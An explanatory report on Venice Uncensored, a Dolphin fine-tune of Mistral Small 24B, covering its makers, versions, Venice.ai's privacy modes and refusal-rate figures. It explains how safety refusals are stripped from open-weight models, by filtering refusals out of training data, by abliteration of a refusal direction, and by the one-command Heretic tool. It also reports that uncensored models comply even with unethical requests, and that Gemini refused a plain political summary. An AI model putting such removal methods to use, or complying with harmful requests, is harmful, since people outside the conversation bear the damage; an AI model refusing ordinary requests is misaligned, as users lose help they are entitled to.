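# Venice Uncensored: the Dolphin fine-tune of Mistral Small made for Venice.ai

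## What is Venice Uncensored, and how was it made?

Venice Uncensored is an AI chat model with 24 billion parameters that the chat service Venice.ai introduced in spring 2025. Venice's selling points are privacy and a lack of content restrictions, and it wanted a model that would answer requests that ChatGPT or Claude refuse. A developer group called Dolphin made one by retraining a model from the French company Mistral AI. Venice offers it as Venice Uncensored, and anyone can download it as Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish models.

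A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict how a text will continue. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with a copy can change the model or run it on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost and can change a model's behavior considerably.

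Most companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A company may also run a separate filter on its service, but that filter isn't included when someone downloads the model. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses requests.

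A system prompt is a block of instructions, placed before a conversation, that sets the model's role and rules. On a commercial service, the company writes it and users rarely see it, while people who run a downloaded model write their own.

### The makers

Venice Uncensored is based on Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, where "2501" stands for January 2025. Mistral released that model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify it, including by removing its refusals, and sell the result without asking permission.

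The Dolphin project, which Eric Hartford started under the name Cognitive Computations, specializes in this stripping. Hartford's group now calls itself Quixi AI and sends visitors who want Dolphin to a separate account, dphn, which belongs to the team behind dphn.ai. In June 2025 the Venice weights were still in the Cognitive Computations account, and the identifier developers use to reach the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many companies' models through one connection, still contains the old name. Hartford's part in the Venice model is unclear. *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b*, an older Cognitive Computations model card, credits Hartford by name with curating and training the model, while the Venice Edition card uses only "we".

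Erik Voorhees, the entrepreneur behind the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched Venice.ai in May 2024 with Jesse Proudman, who had earlier sold a cloud company to IBM. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), the company raised its first outside money in July 2026, $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion. By then it had about 45 employees, three times as many as a year earlier, and reported more than 3.5 million registered users. Venice mostly serves other developers' models, and offered over 200 of them at the time of the funding round. Unlike most of them, Venice Uncensored carries the company's name.

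Dolphin describes the model as a collaboration with Venice, while 10a Labs, a firm that tested how often the model refuses, says Venice commissioned it. Both descriptions can be true, since a client can also collaborate, but they assign responsibility for the design differently. The terms of the arrangement are not public.

### From Mistral's model to an uncensored one

A language model is first trained on a large amount of text, and at that stage it only continues documents. Mistral publishes this raw model as Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501. A developer like Mistral makes the Instruct version by training the raw model further on conversations, which produces most of the behavior users notice. The model now answers a question, where before it might have continued with more questions. It also keeps track of whose turn it is, gives weight to a system prompt, and declines some requests. Uncensoring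 the model means removing the refusals while keeping the other behaviors, which is difficult because the file has no labelled section for refusals that someone could delete.

Dolphin's developers have traditionally prevented refusals by filtering the training data. Much of the public data for fine-tuning consists of answers that people collected from commercial chatbots, including refusals and lectures, so a model trained on it learns to refuse too. Hartford's 2023 essay on uncensored models recommends removing those examples and training on the rest. The developers of the older Dolphin models did this, and they warn on the model card, preserved in the re-upload Hugging Face's *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, that the model will comply with any request, "even unethical ones". They advise anyone who offers it as a service to add their own alignment layer. The team sorted its data on machines from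 the chip company Cerebras, and Cerebras' *Dolphin* (2025) puts the collection at 5 million training samples.

Filtering refusals out of the training data works better on a raw model, which then never learns to refuse, than on one like Mistral's Instruct version, which has already learned to. A model that already refuses needs enough examples of compliance to override that training, and it may still refuse some requests.

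A second method needs no new conversations. It relies on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. While a model reads a request, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues compared these states for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, refusal depended on a single direction in that space. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased the state's component along this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added to it. The second result is better evidence that the direction causes refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

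Editing the weights so that no part of the network can write along that direction makes the erasure permanent. This is called orthogonalization, because everything the network writes is then at right angles to the direction. Hobbyists call it abliteration. Arditi and colleagues found that it did little damage to the models' other abilities. They tested 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, but no Mistral model.

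The makers have not explained which of these methods produced Venice Uncensored. OpenRouter's *Venice* listing describes the model as a fine-tuned variant of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 with the "default safety and alignment layers" removed, though refusals are not stored in a separable part of a model. Fine-tuning on filtered data would fit Dolphin's history. Dolphin could also have combined it with abliteration, which the public description does not rule out.

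### What Dolphin disclosed

Dolphin's model card, the documentation published alongside the weights, gives few technical details. FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* contains a copy. The developers say they aimed to make the most uncensored possible version of Mistral's 24B model for use within Venice. They also say they kept Mistral's chat template, the fixed format that marks where a system prompt or a user's message begins and ends, so software written for Mistral's model works with theirs. Keeping the template is consistent with OpenRouter's description of the Instruct version as the starting point. The developers recommend a low randomness setting and note that the full model needs more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory.

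Much of the rest is a pitch to businesses. The Dolphin team argues that companies renting a model from a closed provider don't control its system prompt, version or ethics, and that the provider can see their queries. With Dolphin, the team says, the system's owner controls all of this.

Dolphin advises users to set a system prompt, because otherwise the model "will act in a default way that might not be what you want", and supplies the prompt with which its own developers got the model "as uncensored as possible". That prompt would be unnecessary if the weights alone had removed every refusal. It seems more likely that the training made the model highly compliant with whatever rules it is given, but left some of Mistral's caution in place when it is given none. This is an inference from the developers' advice, but it implies that a refusal rate (the share of test requests that a model declines)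 means little for this model unless one knows which system prompt the testers used.

Dolphin has not published the training data or procedure for the Venice Edition. It has published no capability scores either, so there are no figures from the makers on whether the model is worse at mathematics or programming than Mistral's original. Third-party catalogues don't provide this comparison either. AI Model Intelligence's *Venice Uncensored 1.2* gives the model 63 out of 100 for coding, but the site awards points for declared features such as tool use and context size rather than test results.

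In some copies of the model card, Dolphin credits the computing provider Targon with eight B200s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. That is roughly one server, so such a project takes little equipment. The developers reported that the much smaller Dolphin 2.6 took two days on four older processors. The Targon credit appears in Hugging Face's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition*, a re-upload of the model by another user. Another re-upload, Hugging Face's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, preserves what looks like an earlier card without the credit. Dolphin probably added it with the April 2026 version. If so, the hardware used for the 2025 original is unknown.

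### Releases and versions

Venice announced Venice Uncensored in the *Venice.ai Change Log* (2025) entry for 28 April to 5 May 2025. At the same time, it reduced its selection to five models, called Uncensored, Reasoning, Small, Medium and Large, and said that DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and an older 72-billion-parameter Dolphin would leave the chat interface by 30 May. Venice said the changes would reduce redundancy, improve the experience for users and make its infrastructure easier to scale. Venice Uncensored's small size probably helped with scaling, since a 24-billion-parameter model costs much less to run than one of 70 billion. Venice later scheduled the old Dolphin for removal from its API, which developers use to connect their own software, on 22 September 2025, and recommended Venice Uncensored as the replacement.

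A week after the launch, Venice dropped Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from the Large slot and replaced the Small model, but kept Venice Uncensored. Venice wrote of Maverick in the *Venice.ai Change Log* (2025) for 6 to 12 May that "Zuck failed us on this one". Dolphin calls Venice Uncensored the new default for all Venice users on its model card, and Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, still described it as the default text model in August 2025.

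The weights became public more than five weeks after the launch. *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025), a page from the hosting company Featherless, gives the publication date as 12 June 2025. OpenRouter listed the model on 9 July. Its *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), dated 15 July, offered free access to the model and advertised a refusal rate of 2.2%.

It is unclear when version 1.1 was released or what it changed. The *Venice.ai Change Log* (2026) lists "Venice Uncensored 1.1" in March 2026 among the models Venice had begun to offer inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading their contents. TypingMind's *Venice Uncensored 1.1* gives a release date of 18 March 2025, which is probably wrong because it is over a month before Venice announced any such model. In March 2026 Dolphin's official repository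 still held the original 47.2 gigabytes of weight files, so either 1.1 was a change in how Venice ran the model, or Dolphin didn't put its weights there.

Version 1.2, from April 2026, was a much bigger step. In the *Venice.ai Change Log* (2026) for 27 March to 21 April, Venice promised better coherence and instruction following, and enabled image input and function calling, which lets a model operate other software. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to 128,000. TAO Daily's *Venice Just Trained Its Flagship Uncensored Model on Bittensor* reports that the training took place on Targon, part of the Bittensor network, which pays computer owners in cryptocurrency. TAO Daily promotes that network, but Dolphin's model card also credits Targon. Dolphin's account lists four builds with Targon in their names, last changed between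 6 and 13 April, though nothing there links them to version 1.2.

Dolphin then uploaded 1.2 over the original. In *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, the user douganger linked to the change and asked for a new compressed copy from mradermacher, who repackages models for ordinary computers. The person who took up the request found it "crazy they even replaced the original model" and wanted to keep the old copies and offer the new ones separately. The longer-context version has different weights under the same name, so people who downloaded the model in 2025 and in the summer of 2026 have different models, and a test of one may not hold for the other. This is awkward given Dolphin's complaint, on the same card, that closed providers change their models silently.

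The new weights may descend from a different Mistral model. Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 handles only text and has a 32,000-token window. Mistral's later 24-billion-parameter releases, Small 3.1 and 3.2, accept images and have a 128,000-token window, and starting from one of them would have been far simpler than adding both features to the older model. Dolphin hasn't confirmed this, and OpenRouter's description still lists the January 2025 model as the base.

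Venice handled the change more carefully than Dolphin did, and gave 1.2 an identifier of its own. Elsewhere the best clue to what a customer gets is the size of the context window (32K and 33K are the same figure, rounded differently):

| Where | Context window | Price per million tokens, in / out | Weights most likely behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venice's API, version 1.2 | 128K | $0.20 / $0.90 | 1.2 |
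| OpenRouter, paid | 128K | $0.20 / $0.90 | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, free | 33K | free | the original or 1.1 |
| Featherless | 32K | $0.70 / $1.16 | the original |

The free version on OpenRouter may not answer requests. In early December 2026, its page still showed a price of zero but lacked the provider and uptime details shown for the paid version. The paid version was running normally in November, from a single provider. One of its heaviest users was SillyTavern, a role-play chat program, with 409 million tokens.

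The developers' one known offshoot of the Venice Edition, Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, is also for role play, and is meant for the characters that Venice's users can talk to. The developers put the Venice Edition through two more rounds of pretraining on text, then lightly fine-tuned it on examples. The model card describes this in one sentence, which is more than they have published about how they trained the Venice Edition itself. The rest of the card is nearly a copy of the Venice Edition's, including the claim that the model is "Venice Uncensored", the new default for all Venice users, which looks like a leftover.

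The claim is out of date for both models anyway. The *Venice.ai Change Log* (2026) records that Venice made GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, its API's default in August 2026. It also records the retirement of the version of Venice Uncensored that ran in sealed processors. Venice's *Model Deprecations* page lists an uncensored version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the default in both the app and the API by 1 December. Venice Uncensored 1.2 remained available, and Venice still labelled it "most uncensored".

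In its catalogue, *Models*, Venice describes the replacement, its new default model, as abliterated. The model has 552 billion parameters, of which only 8 to 16 billion are active at a time, and it can take in a million tokens. Another abliterated model in the catalogue, GLM 5.3 Flash Uncensored, costs $0.165 per million input tokens and $0.55 per million output tokens, both lower than Venice Uncensored's prices.

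## What does Venice promise about privacy and censorship, and what do the promises rest on?

Venice promises not to keep its users' conversations or decide what they may ask. It tells newcomers that their conversations "belong to you alone, not to corporations, not to governments, and not to us". It also argues that other companies' content policies, however well meant, make AI less intelligent because they produce incomplete or slanted answers. It considers refusals patronizing because they imply that people shouldn't ask certain questions.

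*Welcome to Venice AI!* (Çıtak, 2024) quotes Voorhees as saying that Venice doesn't know what people will use it for, that "we don't really care", and that the company isn't trying to "solve any individual user's morality". The Advocates, a libertarian group, places him in a long tradition in *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?* The group argues that people once had to win free speech from kings and inquisitors, and now need a "separation of mind and state" to keep control of the thoughts they put into machines.

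This argument is strongest for opinions and disputed facts. Çıtak asked four chatbots to summarize the 2024 race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Google's Gemini refused, Venice answered in detail, and ChatGPT and Claude answered with older information, so the example is mostly evidence that Gemini was overcautious. The argument is weaker for something like working malware, where the harm falls on people other than the one asking. Venice says content policies often do more damage than the risks they are meant to prevent, but gives no evidence for this.

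At the July 2026 funding round, Voorhees argued instead that the surveillance of people's thoughts was becoming the AI industry's defining risk, ahead of job losses or the power of the models. Proudman pointed out that people now ask chatbots about illness, legal trouble and relationships, and that one breach, disgruntled employee, subpoena or change in government policy could expose all of it. SiliconANGLE reported that Venice's solution is to have no central store of conversations, which leaves nothing to breach, subpoena or sell. Someone can accept this argument and reject the one about censorship, since a service could keep no records and still run a model that refuses requests.

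### The path of a message

When a user types a message into Venice's website or app, the browser stores the conversation history, encrypted, on the user's device and sends the message to Venice over an ordinary encrypted web connection.

The message first reaches Venice's proxy, a server that relays requests, where the web encryption ends. Venice acknowledges in its developer guide, *TEE & E2EE Models*, that an ordinary request arrives as readable text. Venice also receives information about the sender, such as an IP address and perhaps an account. The proxy is therefore the one place on the route where somebody could connect the words to the person. Venice says it doesn't log the words.

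The proxy then passes the text to a GPU provider, a company whose graphics processors run the model. According to *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026), a proposed rewrite of Venice's developer documentation, the provider receives no name, IP address or account data. It does receive the text in readable form, because the model needs that to answer. Venice says that each provider can see one conversation but not the user's whole history or identity. This protects someone who asks about a rash better than someone who pastes in a CV, because the CV contains their name.

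The answer travels back through the proxy to the browser, which saves it. According to Aquino's draft, the GPU provider clears both question and answer from memory without writing them to disk. The draft makes an exception for caching, which saves time and money by temporarily holding in the processor's memory text that a user sends repeatedly.

In *Who can access my data and chat conversations?*, a page in Venice's help centre, Jack goes further and assures users that "no one at Venice and no third party can access your chats". This is a fair description of the saved history, but it is wrong about messages being processed, which both Venice's proxy and the GPU provider handle in readable form. Privacy at that stage rests on Venice's policy and its contracts with the providers.

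Some content also leaves the device for longer. When a user shares a chat, Aquino writes, Venice stores an encrypted copy for 14 days, and only the shared link contains the key. In its *Changelog* (2026), Venice announced encrypted backups for its mobile app that users lock with a passphrase. Its servers also read PDF files until the summer of 2026, when Venice moved that step into the browser.

The promise of "nothing to subpoena" covers only the content of conversations. Venice's *Privacy* lists other data the company may process for billing, abuse prevention and support: account or wallet identifiers, IP addresses, the time of each request, the model selected, the number of tokens, and browser or device details. These records could show that an account used Venice Uncensored for an hour one night, but not what the user asked. Aquino's draft adds that Venice logs events such as creating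 and deleting a chat, and shares email addresses and product events with an outside company, Customer.io. The draft suggests that people who want to reveal less use a VPN and a disposable email address or a crypto wallet.

### Who runs the processors?

Venice's users have noticed that the privacy of their messages depends on who operates the GPUs. In *no bs answer, please*, a post on Venice's feedback board, an anonymous user asked whether Venice runs open-weight models itself or passes requests to companies such as Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. The user complained that Venice's label for private models promises no storage but doesn't specify whose storage it means, and had cancelled a paid subscription over this. Venice has not publicly replied to the post.

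Aquino's draft gives the most direct answer. It says Venice manages a fleet of GPUs across several infrastructure providers, which run software that Venice operates and have agreed to retain no data. The draft also claims that requests for private models never leave Venice's infrastructure and involve no third party. That is hard to reconcile with the use of several providers, unless "infrastructure" includes other companies' machines. SiliconANGLE's account of the funding round supports this reading, since Venice planned to spend some of the money on owning GPUs "rather than renting capacity".

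The meaning of "private" may also have widened. Aquino's draft, from early 2026, used the term only for open-source models on Venice's own fleet and listed xAI's Grok among the models that outside companies run. By that summer Venice was labelling Grok 4.5 and 4.6 private. Venice's current privacy page describes the mode as "contract-enforced", so the label probably now means that whoever runs the model has agreed not to keep the text. In June 2026 Venice also released four models, including GLM 5.2, with their privacy mode listed as "Privacy TBD".

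Aquino lists Venice Uncensored as a private model, so its messages most likely go to rented GPUs running Venice's software. Customers can't check whether the owner of a rented machine copies anything. The draft mentions that Venice was pursuing independent audits, but the current privacy page doesn't mention any.

### Four privacy modes

Venice assigns each model a privacy mode. All four use the same proxy, and they differ in what happens to the text afterwards:

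| Mode | Does Venice's proxy handle readable text? | Can the hardware's operator read it? | What the user relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymized | Yes | Yes | Venice removing the sender's identity, and the outside provider's own policy |
| Private | Yes | Yes | Policy and contracts against keeping the text |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes | No, if the hardware works as designed | The chips, and Venice's policy at the proxy |
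| End-to-end encrypted | No | No, if the hardware works as designed | The chips, and correct encryption and checks on the user's device |

The anonymized mode is mostly for closed models such as Claude and GPT. The outside company sees Venice as its customer, but may keep the text. Aquino's draft puts the retention period at up to 30 days for Anthropic and OpenAI and 55 days for Google.

Venice added the two stronger privacy modes in March 2026. NEAR AI (2026), a company that runs models inside trusted execution environments, announced that Venice's users could choose models where "nobody, including the infrastructure provider, can see the data at all". AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves* reports a second partner, Phala Network, and eleven models at launch, including Venice Uncensored 1.1.

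NEAR AI's announcement overstates how private the first of these modes is. It says Venice sees nothing once a request goes to a sealed environment, but Venice's guide says the request still reaches Venice's proxy as plaintext unless it is end-to-end encrypted. NEAR AI also advertised image models, but Venice limits both modes to text.

In the end-to-end encrypted mode, the user's device encrypts each message so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it, and Venice relays text it can't read. This disables web search, memory and other features that need readable text on Venice's servers. On Venice's website, the encryption code presumably also comes from Venice, so users still have to trust the company to deliver code that encrypts their messages as promised. Developers can avoid this by writing their own program.

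Both modes depend on attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence about itself. According to Cohere, an AI company with a similar product, attestation shows whether the hardware is genuine, its configuration is secure, and it is running the expected code. The hardware signs this evidence with keys that manufacturers such as Intel and Nvidia build into their chips, so ordinary software can't forge the signature. The evidence includes a fingerprint of the loaded software, which changes if anyone alters that software.

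In Venice's version, the user's program sends a random number and checks that the same number comes back, which stops anyone from replaying old evidence. The program should also reject any environment in debug mode, because an operator can look inside it. Venice's server returns a field to report that it has verified the evidence, but the company advises developers not to rely on that field alone, because they would be trusting Venice again. They should examine the Intel and Nvidia evidence themselves and compare the fingerprint with the expected value.

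A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but someone has to read the code to find out whether the program keeps a copy of the conversation. Attestation can't show what Venice's proxy did with a readable message before passing it on, and it doesn't hide the account, IP address or time of a request. Its guarantee also depends on the security of the chips. AI Productivity's claim that the new modes "replace trust with math" is therefore too strong, though a user who makes all the checks needs to trust far fewer people than in private mode.

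Few users of Venice Uncensored can benefit from this now. Aquino's draft lists an end-to-end encrypted version of the model, but Venice retired that version in the summer of 2026, which appears to leave version 1.2 with private mode only. So Venice's "most uncensored" model currently has weaker privacy protection than some others in its catalogue. Phala's *Venice Uncensored 24B* (2026) lists an alternative, Phala's own copy with attestation, available since January 2026 at the same price as Venice's API. The copy's 33,000-token context window suggests that it uses the older weights.

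### OpenRouter and running the model at home

People can also use the model through OpenRouter without becoming Venice's customers. OpenRouter passes each message to Venice, which sends it to the GPU. Venice presumably learns less about the sender, because the request comes from OpenRouter's account, but OpenRouter now handles both the text and the user's identity. In July 2025, OpenRouter advertised Venice Uncensored as "fully private", with no storage or filtering on the server. That describes Venice's service, while OpenRouter's own data policy governs what OpenRouter keeps.

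If users run the downloaded weights at home, no proxy or GPU provider sees their text, and nobody else can add a filter, change the model or retire it. They need either expensive hardware or a compressed version of the model, and with a compressed version they have to trust whoever repackaged it. This is still the strongest option for privacy, and the only one that doesn't depend on anyone's promise about what happens to a message.

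### How uncensored is the service?

Venice began without an uncensored model of its own. It served open models such as Llama 3 and, according to Çıtak, encouraged them to ignore the censorship from their original training, while adding no restrictions itself. The one exception was a setting called Safe Venice, which only paying subscribers could turn off.

Safe Venice mode hides sexual images but doesn't affect text, according to *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a proposal on the company's feedback board. The proposal would extend the mode to written answers. One user commented in September 2025 that the service kept trying to make sexual images from tame prompts, and suspected this was meant to sell upgrades. Venice has left the proposal in its backlog.

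The wider service now blocks more than the slogan suggests. Developer documentation from early 2026 still promised "no content filtering", and Aquino's draft left that promise unchanged. Yet between May and July 2026 Venice added an error message for content policy violations, explanations for blocked images, and a suggestion to try another model when content moderation stops a request. Many of these blocks probably come from outside companies whose models Venice resells, since switching models wouldn't help if Venice blocked the request on every model. Venice also reviews the agents that users publish and rejects some, and it has a likeness check for some media. None of these announcements mentions a filter on what Venice Uncensored writes.

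*Is Venice AI Safe?* (Carter, 2026) describes Venice as a service for people aged 18 and over that doesn't verify their age. Carter writes for AirDroid, which sells parental controls and so has a reason to alarm parents, but the claim fits Venice's design. Venice advertises use without an account, and for those visitors Aquino's draft lists only basic data such as time zone, browser type and IP address, none of which reveals age. Çıtak quotes Venice's chief operating officer, Baker-Taylor, on moderation: "It's not Venice's job to parent the children of the world". If the 2024 rules still apply, a child without a subscription would get filtered images and unfiltered text.

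### Policing abuse without records

If Venice keeps no conversations, it can't give police the chats of someone suspected of using it to plan a fraud, and it can't search old chats for other people doing the same. Monitoring for such abuse is a large part of why other companies keep text for a time. Aquino's draft gives it as the reason OpenAI keeps text for 30 days and Google for 55.

In 2024 Voorhees replied that judging users wasn't Venice's business. By July 2026 the company had softened this position. SiliconANGLE reported that Venice concedes its lighter guardrails invite questions about misuse, and that it says it builds in "some safeguards against illegal activity", without naming them. Voorhees and Proudman's case for keeping no records can also be read as a reply. They argue that a store of records that helps an investigator find one criminal also exposes everyone else's medical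 and legal questions, and that a breach does the same harm however good the reasons for collecting the data were.

Venice can use IP addresses and request patterns to limit or block an account for abuse. In the summer of 2026 it added a button for reporting content, which may help with public characters and shared material. The button will do little about a private chat in which someone gets help with malware, because only the person who asked for the help sees the answer.

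Venice could moderate prompts without keeping records, though. In private mode, its proxy already handles every prompt in readable form, so an automatic filter could check messages there and store nothing. One user objected to the proposal to filter text because Venice would have to read every prompt, "which would break the whole privacy aspect". But private mode's privacy doesn't depend on leaving Venice Uncensored unfiltered, so the lack of a filter is a choice about censorship. With end-to-end encryption, Venice can't read the message, so a filter would have to run on the user's device or inside the sealed environment.

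## How rarely does it refuse, and how does it compare with other uncensored models?

In July 2025, OpenRouter advertised that Venice Uncensored refused 2.2% of test questions, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. OpenRouter did not publish the questions or say how many there were, which Claude model was tested, or what system prompt each model had. The test was probably Venice's own. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) credits the 2.2% figure to Venice's launch post, but it did not run a refusal test itself.

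The test may have had 45 questions, the smallest number that fits all three percentages. That would mean 1 refusal by Venice Uncensored, 32 by Claude and 29 by GPT-4o-mini. There is slight evidence against this. Ludditus' *Venice, Wyoming*, a hostile blog post about the company, copies a description from Venice's app that puts Venice Uncensored's refusal rate at "2.20%", while 1 in 45 is 2.22%. If the second decimal is accurate, the smallest test that fits has 91 questions, but somebody at Venice may just have added a zero to 2.2%.

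A small test gives an imprecise refusal rate, so the last column below shows the 95% interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The intervals were calculated for this report with Wilson's formula.

| Questions in the test | Refusals by Venice Uncensored / Claude / GPT-4o-mini | 95% interval for Venice Uncensored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 1 / 32 / 29 | 0.4% to 11.6% |
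| 91 | 2 / 65 / 58 | 0.6% to 7.7% |
| 500 | 11 / 355 / 320 | 1.2% to 3.9% |

Forty-five questions would be enough to show that Venice Uncensored refused far less than the other two models, but not to distinguish a 2% refusal rate from a 10% one.

### A second count

Featherless' *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) describes a copy of the model that the user askalgore altered with Heretic, a program that removes refusals automatically. It reports that the original refused 10 of 100 requests and the altered copy refused 6.

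Ten refusals in 100 gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%. This overlaps comfortably with the interval for Venice's advertised result if Venice asked 45 questions, barely if it asked 91, and not at all if it asked 500. Even if the results don't match, both counts could be right, because the questions were probably different and the system prompts may have been too. If Venice tested with Dolphin's recommended prompt and askalgore didn't, the prompt alone could explain the gap.

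Featherless calls the altered copy's refusal rate "significantly lower", which is too strong for a difference of four requests. The best case for Heretic is that exactly four requests went from refused to answered and none went the other way. Even then, if chance alone decided the direction of each switch, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

Both figures date from 2025, so neither covers version 1.2. The blog post shows that the app was already using the name 1.1 around July 2025 and giving the 2.20% figure for it, eight months before the change log listed 1.1 among the models in sealed processors. It is unclear whether Venice tested 1.1 separately or reused an older result.

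### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the system prompt. *MinorBench* (2025), a test of how models handle topics unsuitable for children, gave six models the same 299 requests under four system prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenRouter lists at 64%, refused 4.3% of the requests under one prompt and 97.0% under another.

The system prompt affects some models' refusal rates much more than others'. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative system prompts on 36 biology requests. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Venice Uncensored is also based on a Mistral model, though a different one, so its refusal rate probably varies with the prompt too.

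The choice of questions matters about as much. In their main test, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 mainstream models 141 protein-design requests, some involving harmless human proteins and others involving toxins or dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so a model that nobody has uncensored can still refuse almost nothing on a particular test. In one part of the analysis, half of the 18 models tended to hedge on the riskiest requests while still giving some help, which a count of refusals doesn't include.

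The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Venice's 2.2% refusal rate doesn't separate refusals like these from refusals to write malware, so it can't show how much of the difference from Claude comes from requests for opinions and how much from dangerous requests.

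A model that answers everything can still be useless. In *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast compared 23 altered versions of a small Google model, using 400 harmful requests and a set of ability tests. An AI judge decided whether each answer complied. A hundred of the requests asked for copyrighted text, which Google's original model always supplied, so the table also shows the results without them.

| Version | Did not comply, of 400 | Did not comply, of the 300 not about copyright | School maths score |
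| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's original | 277 (69%) | 277 (92%) | 87.0% |
| huihui-ai | 7 (2%) | 7 (2%) | 87.4% |
| Heretic (one of several) | 18 (5%) | 17 (6%) | 88.2% |
| Abliterix | 0 | 0 | 87.1% |
| Obliteratus | 112 (28%) | 109 (36%) | 66.0% |

The original model refuses about two-thirds of the requests, or nearly all of them if the copyright requests are excluded. Obliteratus is a botched edit, although it was by far the most downloaded of the 23, with almost 800,000 downloads. It sometimes returned nothing, sometimes ran on until it hit the length limit, and lost 21 points in maths.

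DreamFast's results don't support Venice's claim that content restrictions make AI less accurate. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favors true statements over popular misconceptions, and all 23 altered versions scored below the original on the test's main multiple-choice measure. Abliterix, which refused nothing, scored 31.6%, compared with 39.7% for the original. These results come from one small model and one imperfect test, which doesn't cover the political questions Venice cares most about.

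*Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition W8A8*, the page for a compressed copy of the Venice model, reports that the uncompressed model solved about 93% of 250 grade-school maths problems, so it is clearly not broken in the way Obliteratus is. Checking whether it got worse during uncensoring would require running the same test on Mistral's original, and even then, grade-school maths is too easy to reveal much subtle damage.

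### From hand-made models to a single command

Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored in 2023, after fine-tuning it on data with the refusals removed. *What does abliteration actually cost* places it among the early uncensored models on Hugging Face. The older Dolphin models were made the same way, and abliteration arrived in 2024. 10a Labs, citing Venice's launch post, reports that the Venice Edition combines the two methods, "using specialized fine-tuning and orthogonalization techniques".

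The Hugging Face account huihui-ai specialises in altering other companies' models. It has 192 uncensored models, 61% of them made from Chinese originals, and 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged these models about 1,800 times. In DreamFast's comparison, the huihui-ai version complied with over 98% of requests and kept its maths ability.

That is close to Venice's advertised 2.2%, and ordinary models refused about two-thirds of the time in both tests. But the models and questions differ, so the results can't show which uncensored model refuses less. A fair ranking would require Venice Uncensored and its rivals to answer the same questions under the same system prompt, and none of the published figures come from such a test. In its *Change Log* (2025), Venice called the new model its "most uncensored model ever", which compares it only with Venice's earlier models.

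*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 preprint by Bahrad Sokhansanj, then at Drexel University, surveyed 8,608 repositories of altered models (a repository is a page holding one model's files). It tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation and criminal instructions. 10a Labs quotes the preprint as finding that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of the unsafe requests, so a typical model described as "uncensored" may still fail to comply about a quarter of the time. Either figure for Venice Uncensored, 2.2% or 10%, would be well below that if the questions were equally provocative.

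Until late 2025, abliterating a model required knowing how to find the refusal direction and edit the weights in code. Heretic, a free program by P. E. Weidmann, reduced this to one command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 afterwards.

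Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole rise. It produced 54% of new uncensored models in early 2026, but other or unidentified methods produced roughly 150 a month, more than the old total. Heretic did make it easier to produce more than one model. About half of its users published only one model with it, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

Within weeks of Heretic's release, a hobbyist ran it on the Venice Edition, whose makers had already set out to remove refusals, and reported even fewer refusals. With only 100 requests tested, it is uncertain whether the edit reduced refusals, but it seems to have changed little else. Featherless gives a KL divergence of 0.01 for the result. KL divergence measures how far one model's predicted probabilities for the next word differ from another's, and zero means no change. DreamFast's most damaged versions of the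 Google model scored between 0.9 and 1.1.

### Who copies these models, and who builds with them

The 10a Labs study is the broadest account of where these models end up. The firm searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using keywords in several languages, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 candidates. The firm kept 12,360, including 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed and repackaged for ordinary computers, or 2.4 copies per original. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model.

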